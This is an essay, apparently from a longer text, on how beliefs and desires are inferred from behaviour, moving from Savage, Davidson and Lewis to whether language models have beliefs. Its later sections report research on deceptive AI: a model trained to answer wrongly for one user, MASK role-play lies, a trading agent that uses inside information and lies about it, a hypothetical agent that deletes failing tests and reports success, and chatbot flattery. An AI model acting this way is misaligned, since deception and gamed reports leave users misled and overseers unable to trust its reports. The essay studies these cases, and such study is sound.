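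The American statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1954 how to derive unique probabilities from a person's choices, but he assumed that a prize is worth the same to her in every state of the world. If ten pounds are worth the same to the woman whether or not it rains, we can infer her probability of rain from the bets she accepts. But she may need the money more when it rains, because she will want a taxi. If ten pounds are worth twice as much to her then, and she thinks the probability of rain is 1/4, she will bet as if it were 2/5.

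Economists call utilities state-dependent when how much a person values a prize depends on which state of the world occurs. In a letter to Savage in 1971, Robert Aumann described a man whose beloved wife is about to have a dangerous operation. Money would mean little to him if she died, so he may prefer a bet on her survival to a bet on a coin toss even if he thinks her chances are no better than 50%.

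Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990) showed that the probabilities an observer infers from someone's bets can depend on which prize the observer assumes to have a constant value. Suppose a dollar will buy 100 yen if one party wins an election and 200 yen if the other does. A trader who values a dollar the same whoever wins, and gives each party a 1/2 chance, will make the same bets as a trader who values a yen the same whoever wins and gives the first party a 2/3 chance.

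In the 1920s, Frank Ramsey proposed starting from an event that the person doesn't care about, such as a coin toss. If she doesn't mind which side wins her the better of two prizes, she must think the sides equally likely, and an observer can use the coin to measure how much she values other things. But the observer must already know that she doesn't care about the coin itself, which is a fact about her desires. The method also can't measure how much she values things that nobody can offer as prizes, such as rain.

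### Dropping the assumption of rationality

So far we have assumed that the woman always chooses what seems best to her. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped this assumption. They asked whether a machine could learn what people want by watching them, given that people often make mistakes.

They suppose that the observer knows a person's whole policy, meaning what she would do in every possible situation. He tries to explain it with a reward function, which states how much she values each outcome, and a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy and may do so badly. Their first result is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner can produce the same policy whatever the reward function is. Even complete knowledge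 of what a person would do therefore doesn't rule out any hypothesis about what she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations does not rule out silly ones either. The woman might be perfectly rational and want only to do what she does. She might want nothing and just behave that way. Or she might want to get soaked and always choose the worst available means. If the simplest explanation of her behaviour were written as a program, a programmer could turn it into any of these by adding a few lines, so none of them is much more complex than the simplest. The true explanation may well be more complex than these, since it has to specify which of her actions are mistakes.

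They conclude that the observer must add assumptions about how desires relate to actions, and that he can't get these from the behaviour itself. This is little cause for alarm in ordinary life, where everyone already relies on such assumptions to interpret other people. But a theory of interpretation has to state and defend them.

### How Davidson and Lewis choose a reading

Donald Davidson, a student of Quine's, called the task of understanding a complete stranger "radical interpretation". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his interpreter starts by observing which sentences the speaker holds true, and in what circumstances. For example, an interpreter can notice that a speaker holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining nearby, without yet knowing what the sentence means.

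Whether a speaker holds a sentence true depends on both what she means by it and what she believes. Davidson separates the two with a principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that the speaker is rational and that her attitudes are broadly like his own, and looks for the reading that makes her most intelligible. If she holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining, he supposes that she believes it is raining and concludes that this is probably what the sentence means. Sometimes the interpreter can make better sense of a person by attributing a false belief. A man who searches an empty drawer for his keys makes more sense if he believes they are there.

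The result is a theory of the speaker's language. It contains a limited number of axioms, for example that "der Schnee" refers to snow and that "ist weiss" applies to white things, which together imply when each sentence is true. The axioms are needed because pairing a single sentence with a truth condition can be correct but useless for interpretation. For example, "Der Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green, since snow is white and grass is green. The interpreter can reject this pairing when he finds that speakers hold other sentences containing "Schnee" true where there is snow and no grass.

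Davidson later extended the method to desires by asking which of two sentences a speaker would prefer to be true. He credited Ramsey with first seeing how to separate what a person wants from what she thinks likely. But he adopted the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, which works with preferences about which sentences are true and doesn't need gambles on a neutral event like Ramsey's coin.

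David Lewis starts from more data and asks for more principles. He supposes that the interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he moves and what causes him to do so. Lewis wants to know what those facts determine about Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. He requires a reading to satisfy six principles:

| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and desires what he ought to in his situation, with some allowance for error |
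| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does |
| Truthfulness | He is willing to assert only what he thinks very probably true |
| Generativity | The meanings of his sentences follow from a finite set of fairly simple rules |
| Manifestation | His beliefs and desires normally show in his dispositions to speak and act |
| Triangle | What he means and believes stays the same whatever language the interpreter uses to report it |

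Lewis thought Davidson had concentrated too much on language and neglected the principles of rationalization and truthfulness. Lewis's interpreter first uses Karl's behaviour to work out what Karl believes and wants. The interpreter then assumes that Karl mostly says what he believes, and uses this assumption to work out what Karl's sentences mean.

These principles rule out many of the troublesome readings. Rationalization excludes the reading on which the woman wants to be soaked and always fails. The interpreter can also use charity to choose between the two probabilities of rain. If she has just read a forecast that gives rain a 25 percent chance, and has no reason to doubt it, then she ought to believe that the chance is about 1/4. But charity helps much less if she relies on an ache in her knee, or if the interpreter has no idea how much a person in her position ought to mind getting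 wet.

In 1974 Lewis doubted that two readings could satisfy all six principles perfectly and still attribute radically different beliefs and desires. He added that such a case would only show that he had missed a principle. This makes his position hard to test, because no example could count against it. He was less concerned about smaller differences, and suspicious of any method that was supposed to settle whether "gavagai" applied to lasting rabbits or to brief stages of them.

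### One belief, two translations

The readings of the woman with the umbrella differ in how strongly she believes that it will rain, but on all of them her belief is about rain. If translation is indeterminate, interpreters can also disagree about the content of a belief.

*Indeterminacy of Translation and Indeterminacy of Belief* (Darmstadter, 1974) describes a problem that indeterminate translation creates for belief. Suppose a speaker sincerely agrees to a sentence S, and two equally acceptable translation manuals render S as A, which is true, and as B, which is false. If both translations are correct, believing S seems to be the same as believing A and also the same as believing B. Believing A would then be the same as believing B, and a single belief would be both true and false. Quine took this to show that something is wrong with the ordinary notion of belief, rather than to refute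 the indeterminacy of translation. He doubted whether it even made sense to ask which of the two the speaker really believed.

Darmstadter thinks that such a situation would not last. People predict what others will do partly by imagining what they themselves would do if they agreed to the same sentences. Two bilingual people, Xavier and Yvonne, might use different manuals. Xavier treats S as equivalent to A, while Yvonne treats it as equivalent to B. When Xavier hears Yvonne agree to S, he expects her to agree to A as well. He may be wrong, and he will then misunderstand what she believes and make mistakes about what she will do. Bilingual people could predict one another better if they all adopted the same manual, so Darmstadter expects them to do so. It would then matter in practice which belief someone attributed to a foreigner.

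This is a good reason to expect bilingual communities to end up with one manual, though Darmstadter admits that his arguments fall well short of proof. It is weaker as an objection to Quine. Darmstadter allows that before the bilinguals agree, there may be no fact about which translation is correct. If they could have settled on either manual, then by agreeing they create a convention rather than discover what the speakers meant all along. The argument also applies only to differences that lead to mistaken predictions. Davidson's scheme on which "Rome" refers to an area south of Rome would never lead to any, because it adjusts all the other words to match.

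### Is the variation harmless?

Davidson thought interpreters could accept several correct readings without concluding that beliefs were unreal. In *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001), he compares attributing beliefs with measuring temperature or weight. Nobody thinks weight is unreal because we can record it in pounds or kilograms. We use the numbers to keep track of how objects compare, rather than to describe something inside them, and many sets of numbers can do this. In the same way, he argues, we use our own sentences to keep track of another person's beliefs, and different sentences can do this equally well. An interpreter only has to stick to one scheme, just as someone recording temperatures must not switch between Fahrenheit and Celsius without saying so.

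The comparison with temperature scales works well for the two references of "Rome", which never lead to different verdicts on whether a sentence is true. But Davidson also accepts a kind of indeterminacy that does lead to different verdicts. He reports that he often calls things green that other people call blue. He may be mistaken about the colours of those things, or he may use the words slightly differently. An interpreter could accept either explanation and adjust the rest of the interpretation to fit. Some of Davidson's remarks about colour are false on the first explanation and true on the second, whereas changing the temperature scale never turns a correct report into a mistake.

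Davidson replies that he knows what he thinks on either account, namely that the things he calls green are green. That may be enough for him to know his own thoughts, but others can't tell from it whether he is wrong about the colours. He also points out that the comparison has a limit, because people can agree about the properties of numbers before they measure anything but must already interpret one another to agree about what their sentences mean.

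The umbrella example is also a poor fit, even though a simple rule converts one reading into the other. Both readings measure the woman's belief on the same scale, from 0 for impossible to 1 for certain, but give it different values. She thinks rain is less likely than not under one reading but not the other.

Daniel Dennett accepts that such disagreements may have no right answer. He recommends predicting complicated systems by taking the intentional stance, which means assuming that a system is rational, working out what it ought to believe and want, and expecting it to act accordingly. We don't need this stance for an alarm clock, whose behaviour we can predict from its design, but it is very useful for a person or a chess computer. In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett argued that beliefs are patterns in behaviour, and that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description than listing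 every detail. One observer may prefer a simple pattern with many exceptions, and another a more complicated pattern with fewer. Both observers may predict well and still disagree about particular beliefs.

Davidson objects that we can't predict what someone will do from a list of their attitudes without a theory of how attitudes lead to action, so getting different predictions from two lists doesn't prove that the lists conflict. He also doubts that beliefs can be patterns, because patterns are abstract and beliefs have effects. Dennett could reply that the effects come from the person, and that the pattern describes her.

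More seriously, preferring short descriptions doesn't rule out absurd ones. "She wants to stay dry and chooses well" is about as short as "she wants to get soaked and chooses badly", and both have the same exceptions. Dennett can reject the second only because the intentional stance assumes rationality from the start.

The philosopher Devin Curry (2020) goes further than Dennett, arguing in *Interpretivism and norms* that interpreters do not even share a standard for attributing beliefs. He imagines a priest and a deacon discussing a parishioner who says she is "not so sure about the whole Easter thing" but attends mass every Sunday and never misses a bible study or a barbecue. Although they agree about everything she does, thinks and feels, the deacon concludes that she does not believe in the resurrection, while the priest, who regards taking part in church life as the best sign of faith,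 concludes that she does.

Davidson would tell the priest and the deacon to look for the interpretation that makes the parishioner most intelligible, and Dennett would tell them to look for the one that best predicts her behaviour. Curry cites psychological evidence that people attribute beliefs for many other purposes, such as judging or influencing others, and that their ideas of what a believer is like vary between cultures and individuals. He concludes that the parishioner believes in the resurrection relative to the priest's model of belief but not relative to the deacon's, much as a berry may have one colour for a human and another for a bear. He denies that this is like a choice of temperature scale, because the two men's models pick out different patterns in her life.

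Curry seems right that neither the deacon nor the priest has to be mistaken about her. But since they agree about all her dispositions, they could drop the word "believe" and describe her as sceptical but reverent, as Curry suggests. Their disagreement therefore looks more like one about whether something is a hill or a mountain than one about what she is like. It may still matter, since the deacon wants to persuade her and the priest wants to encourage her. Curry also expects people in the same culture to agree about most beliefs.

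Realists reject the whole approach. According to Curry, most philosophers of mind identify beliefs with states that play a certain role inside the believer, and that role does not depend on the observer. On this view, the parishioner either is in the relevant state or isn't, or perhaps she is in a mixed state that both men ought to recognise.

Internal facts could help. Suppose neuroscientists found one signal in the woman's brain that rose when she saw dark clouds, and another that rose when she was wearing suede shoes. They could then guess fairly well that the first reflected her beliefs about rain and the second her dislike of getting wet. But they would still need to know what signal strength corresponds to a probability of 1/4. If they worked this out from her choices, the rule for rescaling probabilities and stakes would apply again. Realists need another way to fix the scale, perhaps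 by measuring how the signal changes with the actual frequency of rain.

### Interpreting chatbots

According to interpretationism, having a belief means behaving in a way that is best explained by attributing that belief. The subject can be made of anything, so the view extends easily to machines. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) apply it to language agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and act. They discuss an agent that plans a Valentine's Day party in a simulated world. They argue that unless the agent has the goal of holding the party, little connects its many conversations during the day or explains why the party gradually takes shape.

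A chatbot that only produces text is a harder case, because its words might get their meaning entirely from people. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine the view that language models are cultural technologies, like libraries and photocopiers. A photocopied page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare because somebody wrote the original, even if the page blew into the machine by accident. They argue that a language model's new sentences can be meaningful in a similar way. The words inherit their meanings from the training text, and the model reliably combines them into intelligible sentences because that text was intelligible.

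New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person and state true facts using the name. ChatGPT described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, became paranoid, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. They take the name to refer to Robespierre. Probably nobody had used the name for him in the training text, so its reference can't come from there.

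They consider whether the answer's meaning could come from other people's intentions, including the user's. But they think the answer would still refer to Robespierre if a program generating random prompts had produced the same request, with no user intending anything. They find it more promising to look to the reader, but a reader could understand the same words just as easily if the wind had formed them in sand, and those words would mean nothing.

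If the model has intentions, a simpler explanation is that it intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. This would also predict how it answers further questions about her. Lederman and Mahowald don't count every convenient description as a good explanation. For example, saying that an apple wants to reach the ground is no simpler than citing gravity, and it predicts less about what the apple would do in other circumstances. In a preprint, they conclude that anyone with some confidence in interpretationism should become more confident that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They are more cautious in the abstract of the published version, where they write only that interpretationists "may hold" this view.

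Philosophers have since challenged several steps of the argument. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, agree that literal meaning requires certain intentions, but argue that language models can't plausibly have them, so their outputs have no literal meaning. An interpretationist would ask what those intentions require beyond suitable behaviour. Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, holds that the outputs can be meaningful and true even though no chain of human communication connects the model's names with their bearers, and appeals to the intentions behind the model's design. Lederman and Mahowald had already raised a difficulty for this kind of proposal. If one team built a model to measure sentence probabilities and another built the same model as a chatbot, it would be odd for only the chatbot to produce meaningful text.

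A different objection is that interpretationism sets too low a standard for belief. In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita argues that it attributes mental states to too many artificial systems. Lederman and Mahowald accept a low standard, noting that rabbits and spiders have beliefs too. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, also defend a modest form of attributing mental states to models. They examine arguments that a model's apparently intelligent behaviour is too fragile, or that its training explains the behaviour without mental states, and find neither decisive. They are willing to attribute beliefs and desires if having them requires little, but are more cautious about consciousness.

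In *Superficialism about Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2025) thinks that full belief involves conscious experience as well as behaviour. He proposes the term "belief*" for a state that has the behavioural side of belief, whether or not it is conscious. This lets people discuss what a machine will do without settling whether it feels anything, though he expects them to forget the asterisk.

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods for looking inside a model, which some philosophers prefer to behavioural evidence, are too fragile to show by themselves whether the model has beliefs. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider both internal representations and dispositions to act, and find the evidence suggestive but not decisive.

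### How much content behaviour can fix

Even if interpretationism is true, a machine's behaviour may settle some questions about its beliefs and leave others open. The case for attributing a belief is strongest when many different actions depend on one piece of information. Schwitzgebel imagines a nursing robot that left some pills in a drawer yesterday. Somebody moves them while it is away. At pill time the robot goes to the drawer, tells other people that the pills are there, and, when it finds the drawer empty, asks who moved them. This behaviour is hard to make sense of unless the robot believed that the pills were in the drawer. The robot might still be thinking of undetached parts of pills, but the same possibility applies to human nurses.

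"Marion Starlight" is less clear. Robespierre is the most natural guess, but his allies Saint-Just and Couthon also sat on the Committee of Public Safety and died with him. The famous pamphlet on the third estate sounds more like the one by Sieyès, but he survived the Revolution. An interpreter could ask the model whom it meant. If the interpreter restarted the conversation many times from the same point, and the model answered "Robespierre" in half the runs and "Saint-Just" in the rest, its behaviour would support the claim that it was describing a French revolutionary but give no reason to say which one. It is also unclear whether such an answer reports an earlier intention or is only the next move in a game.

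Unstable answers cause the same trouble for ordinary beliefs. In March 2025 Schwitzgebel found that ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs and sometimes the reverse, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave inconsistent answers about which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. He concluded that the models probably had no belief* about these matters, although he was willing to say that such models know that Paris is the capital of France. Both models are now old, and their mistakes about chemistry are weak evidence about current ones. An interpreter still has to check, for each subject, whether a model's answers and inferences are stable enough to attribute a belief.

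It is hard to tell from a model's choices how strongly it believes something. A model that writes software may run every test before making a small change because it thinks an error is likely, or because it thinks an error is unlikely but would be very serious. Its developers can tell it that only one change in a thousand causes an error and see whether it still runs every test. To interpret the result, they must assume that the model believes them and that they know what it cares about. People make similar assumptions about each other, but they can rely on having similar bodies, needs and experiences, whereas developers have much less in common with a model.

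Desires raise the same problem in a form that doesn't depend on exact numbers. In *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply interpretationism to desires, asking which ones would best explain what the chatbot does. Suppose it points out a serious flaw in a user's business plan. It may want to help her, or it may want her approval and believe that she respects frank criticism. An interpreter could check whether the chatbot flatters users who plainly dislike criticism. If it does, that counts against a simple desire to help, unless it believes that discouraging these users would harm them more than a bad plan would.

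Lewis would try to work out what a subject believes and wants from all of its behaviour before relying on the assumption that it speaks truthfully. With a chatbot that can only write, almost all the evidence consists of sentences, so the interpreter has to assume something about its truthfulness almost from the start. A model that can also run code, spend money or send messages provides more kinds of evidence. If it tells a user that her plan is sound but refuses to put any of her budget into it, the interpreter has a reason to doubt what it said.

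## What supports a belief or intention attribution to a language model

People use mental terms for one another even though the terms are only loosely tied to anything observable. On Quine's account, three things make this possible. People show outward signs of their mental states, including by describing them. They extend the terms to new cases in similar ways, because they have similar bodies and training. And the terms are useful for predicting and explaining what others do. Any of these could be weaker or missing for a language model.

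### Assent from a trained speaker

Quine proposed studying assent in place of belief, and chatbots are in one respect ideal subjects for this. A researcher can ask a chatbot the same question a thousand times, reword it, and restart the conversation so that earlier answers don't affect later ones.

But assent is a good substitute only if it usually comes from belief, and developers train models to give some answers and avoid others. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) mentions a model that researchers trained to give wrong answers to any user called Alice. When Alice asks, the model would assent to the same falsehoods whether it still has the right answers and a reflex overrides them, or the training has made it believe that the right answer depends on who is asking.

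Human assent can be insincere too. A student might say that Homer was blind only because the examiner expects it. But the student has a reason for saying so, which one could discover by seeing what the student tells a different examiner, whereas a language model may give an answer only because it was trained to.

A model's answers also depend on the text that precedes them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which anxiety-inducing prompts raised models' scores on anxiety questionnaires, and relaxation prompts partly reversed the increase. Much the same happens to people, so the change alone is no reason to dismiss the answers. A more serious problem is that the same model can play a character who claims to be conscious and, just as well, a character who denies it.

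### Secret agents and false identities

Role-play makes it hard to tell whose belief an answer expresses. In one prompt from MASK, a test of honesty in language models, the model is cast as a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. Only the agent knows that there has been an incident, and the President asks whether the documents are secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that they were secure. It also described its posture as "ramrod straight" and mentioned the adrenaline in its veins.

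MASK counts this reply as dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was talking to the President, and they take the stage directions as a sign that it was writing fiction. They asked several Google models whether such prompts were likely to come up in real use. All but one of the models rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users. When asked for the probable job of a prompt's author, Gemini 2.5 Pro often named an AI safety researcher for the MASK prompts but rarely for the real ones.

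We can't tell from these answers what Gemini believed while it was playing the agent, because the question itself may have raised the suspicion. Similarly, someone absorbed in a novel will agree, if asked, that none of it happened.

Smith and colleagues also tested how firmly a model keeps to what it says about itself. When they told Gemini after a MASK prompt that it could stop role-playing and asked it about itself, it almost always went back to describing itself as Gemini. They then told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba. Gemini kept to this identity under ordinary questioning, but gave it up when they presented convincing evidence that it could not be Qwen. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen or giving it a much less plausible character to play did not have the same effect.

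They conclude that the plain statement changed what Gemini believed about itself, so it was not lying when it said it was Qwen. Its response to evidence supports this, because evidence ought to change a belief but need not change a performance. However, obedience could also explain the results. An obedient model might drop a pretence under serious questioning, because an instruction to pretend implies that the pretence can end, but keep an identity that its instructions presented as fact.

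A question about what Gemini believes about its identity has to specify the conversation, because a single sentence in the conversation can change that belief, while few people would change their minds about who they are because of a sentence they read. Smith and colleagues think that asking a question in several wordings is often enough to find out what a model believes in a given context. But this method fails in the cases that worry them most, because a model that is keeping up a lie will give the same false answer to every wording.

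### Checking words against actions

With people, the most convincing evidence of insincerity is an action that doesn't fit what they say. Smith and colleagues point out that acting and speaking are hardly distinct for a model that can only converse. So if a chatbot contradicts itself, an interpreter has two statements and no obvious way to tell which, if either, expresses a belief.

When a model works as an agent, its developers can record every step, and that record can provide evidence of what the model believed or intended. Suppose an agent reports that a program has passed all its tests. If the record shows that three tests failed and the agent then deleted them, an interpreter has good reason to think the agent had registered the failures. If the agent never ran the tests, the report may only be careless.

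Actions can also be part of a role. In another common test, a model plays a trading program called Alpha that receives an inside tip. If it trades on the tip, which company policy forbids, its boss asks whether it had inside information. Both the trade and a false answer may be part of a story the model is continuing. Even an agent that trades with real money might have taken the situation for a test.

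Outward signs can support attributing beliefs to language models, but they do so better for some models than for others. An agent's plans, searches and corrections can serve as criteria for "believes", much as a traveller's pacing and glances at the clock do. For a model that only converses, the interpreter has to rely on its assent to statements, and training and prompts can change assent more easily than any other sign.

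### Words learned from other people's feelings

Likeness between a language model and a human speaker is harder to find. Quine's child extends "anxiety" to new cases because they feel similar to earlier ones. A language model learns the word from what people have written about their own anxiety and other people's. It can learn that anxiety is common before exams, keeps people awake and is more like fear than shame, and it can apply the word very well to a character in a story. But nothing in this process connects the word to a state of the model itself.

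*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) similarly argues that human writing contains a rich set of relations among emotions such as fear, anger, joy and shame, so a model that learns to predict the writing may inherit those relations without having emotions of its own. When such a model describes itself, nearly all its mental terms start out as relation-only terms. For example, it has learned what counts as evidence of anxiety in people but not in a language model.

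Models may also misuse "believe" when they talk about people. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) summarises a study which found that models may not reliably acknowledge a user's false beliefs. This resembles the mistake about "think" that van Elswyk attributes to young children, though the cause is probably different, since models have read about many false beliefs. Perhaps developers have trained models so thoroughly to correct errors that they correct a false belief when they should only acknowledge that the user holds it.

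### Reports of injected thoughts

We can treat people's reports of their own states as evidence because the reports closely match their behavior. To find out whether a model's reports deserve similar trust, we need to know what state the model is in. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) solved this problem by putting the state into the model himself. Lindsey works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The results were first released in 2025.

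The experiment works in three steps:

1. Ask a model to talk about a word such as "bread", and record its activations, the numbers it computes while processing the request. Subtract its average activations for other words. What remains is a pattern that stands for bread.
2. Tell the model that researchers can inject thoughts into it, and ask whether it detects one.
3. Add the pattern to the model's activations while it reads the question and answers, and compare the answer with its answers when nothing has been added.

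Lindsey counts a model's report about its own state as introspective only if the report is correct and meets three other conditions. First, the report must depend on the state it describes. A model might correctly call itself a neural network only because its developers taught it to. Second, this dependence must run through the inside of the model. Otherwise, the model could report that it is thinking about bread only because its earlier sentences keep mentioning bread. Third, the model must in some way represent the fact that it is having the thought, rather than simply producing the word. Lindsey has only indirect evidence that models meet this third condition.

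Claude Opus 4.1 met Lindsey's test in about 20 percent of trials when he injected the pattern at the best place and strength. In those trials, it reported detecting a thought before the injected word had appeared in its answer, and it then named the word correctly. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released Claude models claimed to detect anything. The injections also did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions. In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean", and Opus 4.1 replied that it detected no injected thought and that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed.

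The results depended heavily on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection. He told VentureBeat that the experiments were "on hard mode" because nothing in training had prepared Claude for the task. He also warned against believing everything a model says about itself.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large open models, using 821 concepts. One of them, Qwen, reported an injected thought in up to 53.9 percent of its usable answers, depending on where they injected the pattern, but named the right concept in at most 13.9 percent. Nearly three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". They conclude that the models can detect that something is odd without detecting what it is. When a model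 does name the right concept, it may do so only because the injection makes it talk about that concept.

Some of the "yes" answers had nothing to do with introspection. At one setting, Qwen said in 29 percent of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16 percent it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said "yes" to the main question more often than to either of these, so Lederman and Mahowald think there is a real effect at that setting. If they are right, an answer like "I notice a thought about bread" may be decent evidence that the model has noticed something, but poor evidence that the thought was about bread.

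Training also affects the reports. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues (2026) found that a version of Google's Gemma with no training as an assistant claimed to detect a thought about 40 percent of the time, whether or not they had injected one. The trained version made no false claims but detected only 10.8 percent of the injections. They suspected that training the model to refuse requests had also taught it to deny having thoughts. When they removed the activation pattern responsible for refusals, the model detected 63.8 percent of the injections, while false claims rose only to 7.3 percent. A model's "no" may therefore be weak evidence that the information is unavailable inside it.

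The main objection to these experiments is that the models may only be noticing that something is unusual. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials that left the activations alone and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept. When the only choices were an injected thought or nothing, the models that had done well on the original test often chose the injected thought. Adding a third choice, that somebody had manipulated the text, did not fix this. Llama 3.1 70B did little better than chance, and Qwen usually answered that nothing had happened.

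*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) found a related confusion in which models that can process pictures frequently reported an injected concept as something they could see.

Singh and colleagues also argue that even perfect detection would not prove introspection in the strong sense. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number got too large, and always be right without representing any of its own states. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) provides part of the evidence critics want. It kept the visible text the same, varied where the intervention took place, and found internal components that affect which position the model reports. This is evidence that the reports depend on internal changes, but because the simple program's reports would also depend on them, it does not show that the model represents its own states.

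Whether a model's reports can serve as criteria depends more on their reliability than on whether the model introspects in the strong sense. People trust a thermometer because it has been right before, even though it does not represent its own states. The models often name the wrong thought or mistake a strange prompt for an injected thought, which counts against their reports. Quine's advice about human introspection applies well here: use it to suggest hypotheses for experiments to test, and favour terms for which there is often behavioural evidence.

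### A state that changes behaviour but not reports

A model can also be in a state that clearly affects what it does and still not report it. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) added a pattern of activations to three fairly small open models while they worked on neutral tasks. Other researchers had found that this pattern distinguishes descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other unpleasant things. Ferrara then asked the models whether anything had changed and had them choose between pain, sadness, fear, an unemotional push and nothing. Since the pattern also alters what a model writes, Ferrara compared these answers with the same model's answers when it was given the altered text without the added pattern.

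The largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, never named pain in 2,880 trials with the pattern. Keeping the pattern active while the models answered made little difference. No model named pain in more than 1.9 percent of trials when the pattern was at about the strength the earlier researchers had used.

Yet a simple classifier could tell the pain pattern from the sadness pattern with at least 98 percent accuracy by reading the activations just before the model answered. The pattern also strongly affected behaviour. When Qwen2.5-32B could either delete a user's photographs or turn on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in at least 80 percent of trials with the pain pattern and at most 29 percent with the sadness pattern.

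Calling the pattern "pain" is itself a doubtful attribution. When Ferrara had models complete prompts that ended in "I feel:", the pattern produced words such as "guilty", "ashamed" and "worthless", but never a word for physical pain. If the state is more like shame, a model that doesn't call it pain isn't mistaken. But whatever the state was, the models could have correctly said that something had changed. Without modifications to its training, Qwen2.5-32B always answered that nothing had changed.

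Similar gaps between behaviour and internal states may exist in larger models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic found 171 patterns that represent emotions and affect what a model does. A model could seem composed while its pattern for desperation was highly active.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which introduced the method that Ferrara used, also found that eight open models failed to report other interventions better than chance. Stronger models may do better, since all of Ferrara's models are much weaker than Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers in Lindsey's experiments.

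Training can supply the missing connection. Ferrara trained a small addition to the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models to report the injected state. The text of the training conversations was the same whatever the state was, so the models could get the answer only from their activations. After training, they named the right state on every new task. This resembles how Jones trains Dick to report his thoughts in Sellars's myth.

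But the trained models were bad at extending the words to new states. After learning to report some states, they reported many new ones as no state at all and gave most of the others the name of a similar state they had already learned. This misnaming is at least a little like Quine's child calling a new feeling "anxiety", but reporting no state is not. Because the models did this so often, success with one mental term is a poor reason to trust a model's use of the next.

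### Mrs T and President McKinley

Even a reliable "yes" may not express the belief it seems to express. In *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, the philosopher Stephen Stich describes Mrs T, who had worked for his family. She was a young woman when President William McKinley was assassinated in 1901, and the news shocked her deeply. In old age she gradually lost her memory. Shortly before her death she could still say that McKinley had been assassinated, but she didn't know what an assassination was, what dying was, or whether McKinley was alive or dead, and she couldn't say whether she herself had died.

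Almost everyone Stich asked thought that Mrs T no longer believed that McKinley had been assassinated. He uses this against theories that identify a belief only by its potential causes and effects. If her other memories had come back, the one remaining memory would have interacted with them as before, so such a theory implies that she still believed it.

In *A Content Theory of Belief*, Stich proposes that saying someone believes that p means she is in a state similar to the one that would normally lead the speaker to say "p" sincerely. The two states can be similar in their causes and effects, in the beliefs that surround them, and in what they refer to, and the context determines how much each kind of similarity counts. Mrs T's state became less and less similar to other people's belief about McKinley, but she did not stop believing it on any particular day.

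Stich changes the story to show how context matters. Suppose Mrs T thinks that her husband is receiving electric shocks. She can stop them by pressing a red button if McKinley was assassinated and a green one if he wasn't. She rushes to the red button. Now it seems natural to say that she does so because she believes that McKinley was assassinated. Similarly, the producers of a quiz show might say that a child knows that E = mc², while a physics teacher would deny it.

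Unlike Mrs T, today's language models can explain who shot McKinley, who succeeded him and what it means to die. Her case is more relevant to beliefs that researchers try to create by training a model on invented documents in which some false claim is true. Smith and colleagues report that this sometimes fails, especially if the claim is implausible. A model that repeats the claim but doesn't use it when answering related questions is much like Mrs T.

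Text-only models lack the connection Mrs T kept between words and what she could see and touch. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss the objection that such models cannot understand anything about the outside world. On Stich's account, the missing connection seems to matter only in some contexts. People usually describe a blind person's beliefs about colours in the same words as anyone else's. Similarly, we can say that a model believes stop signs are red when it is helping someone prepare for a driving test, but hesitate to say so when we are asking whether it could recognise one.

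### Content from outside the model

In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), the philosophers Cappelen and Dever look outside an AI system for what gives its outputs meaning. They imagine a neural network, SmartCredit, that gives a woman named Lucie a credit score of 550. A bank then turns down her mortgage application, and she wants to know what makes the number an assessment of her creditworthiness.

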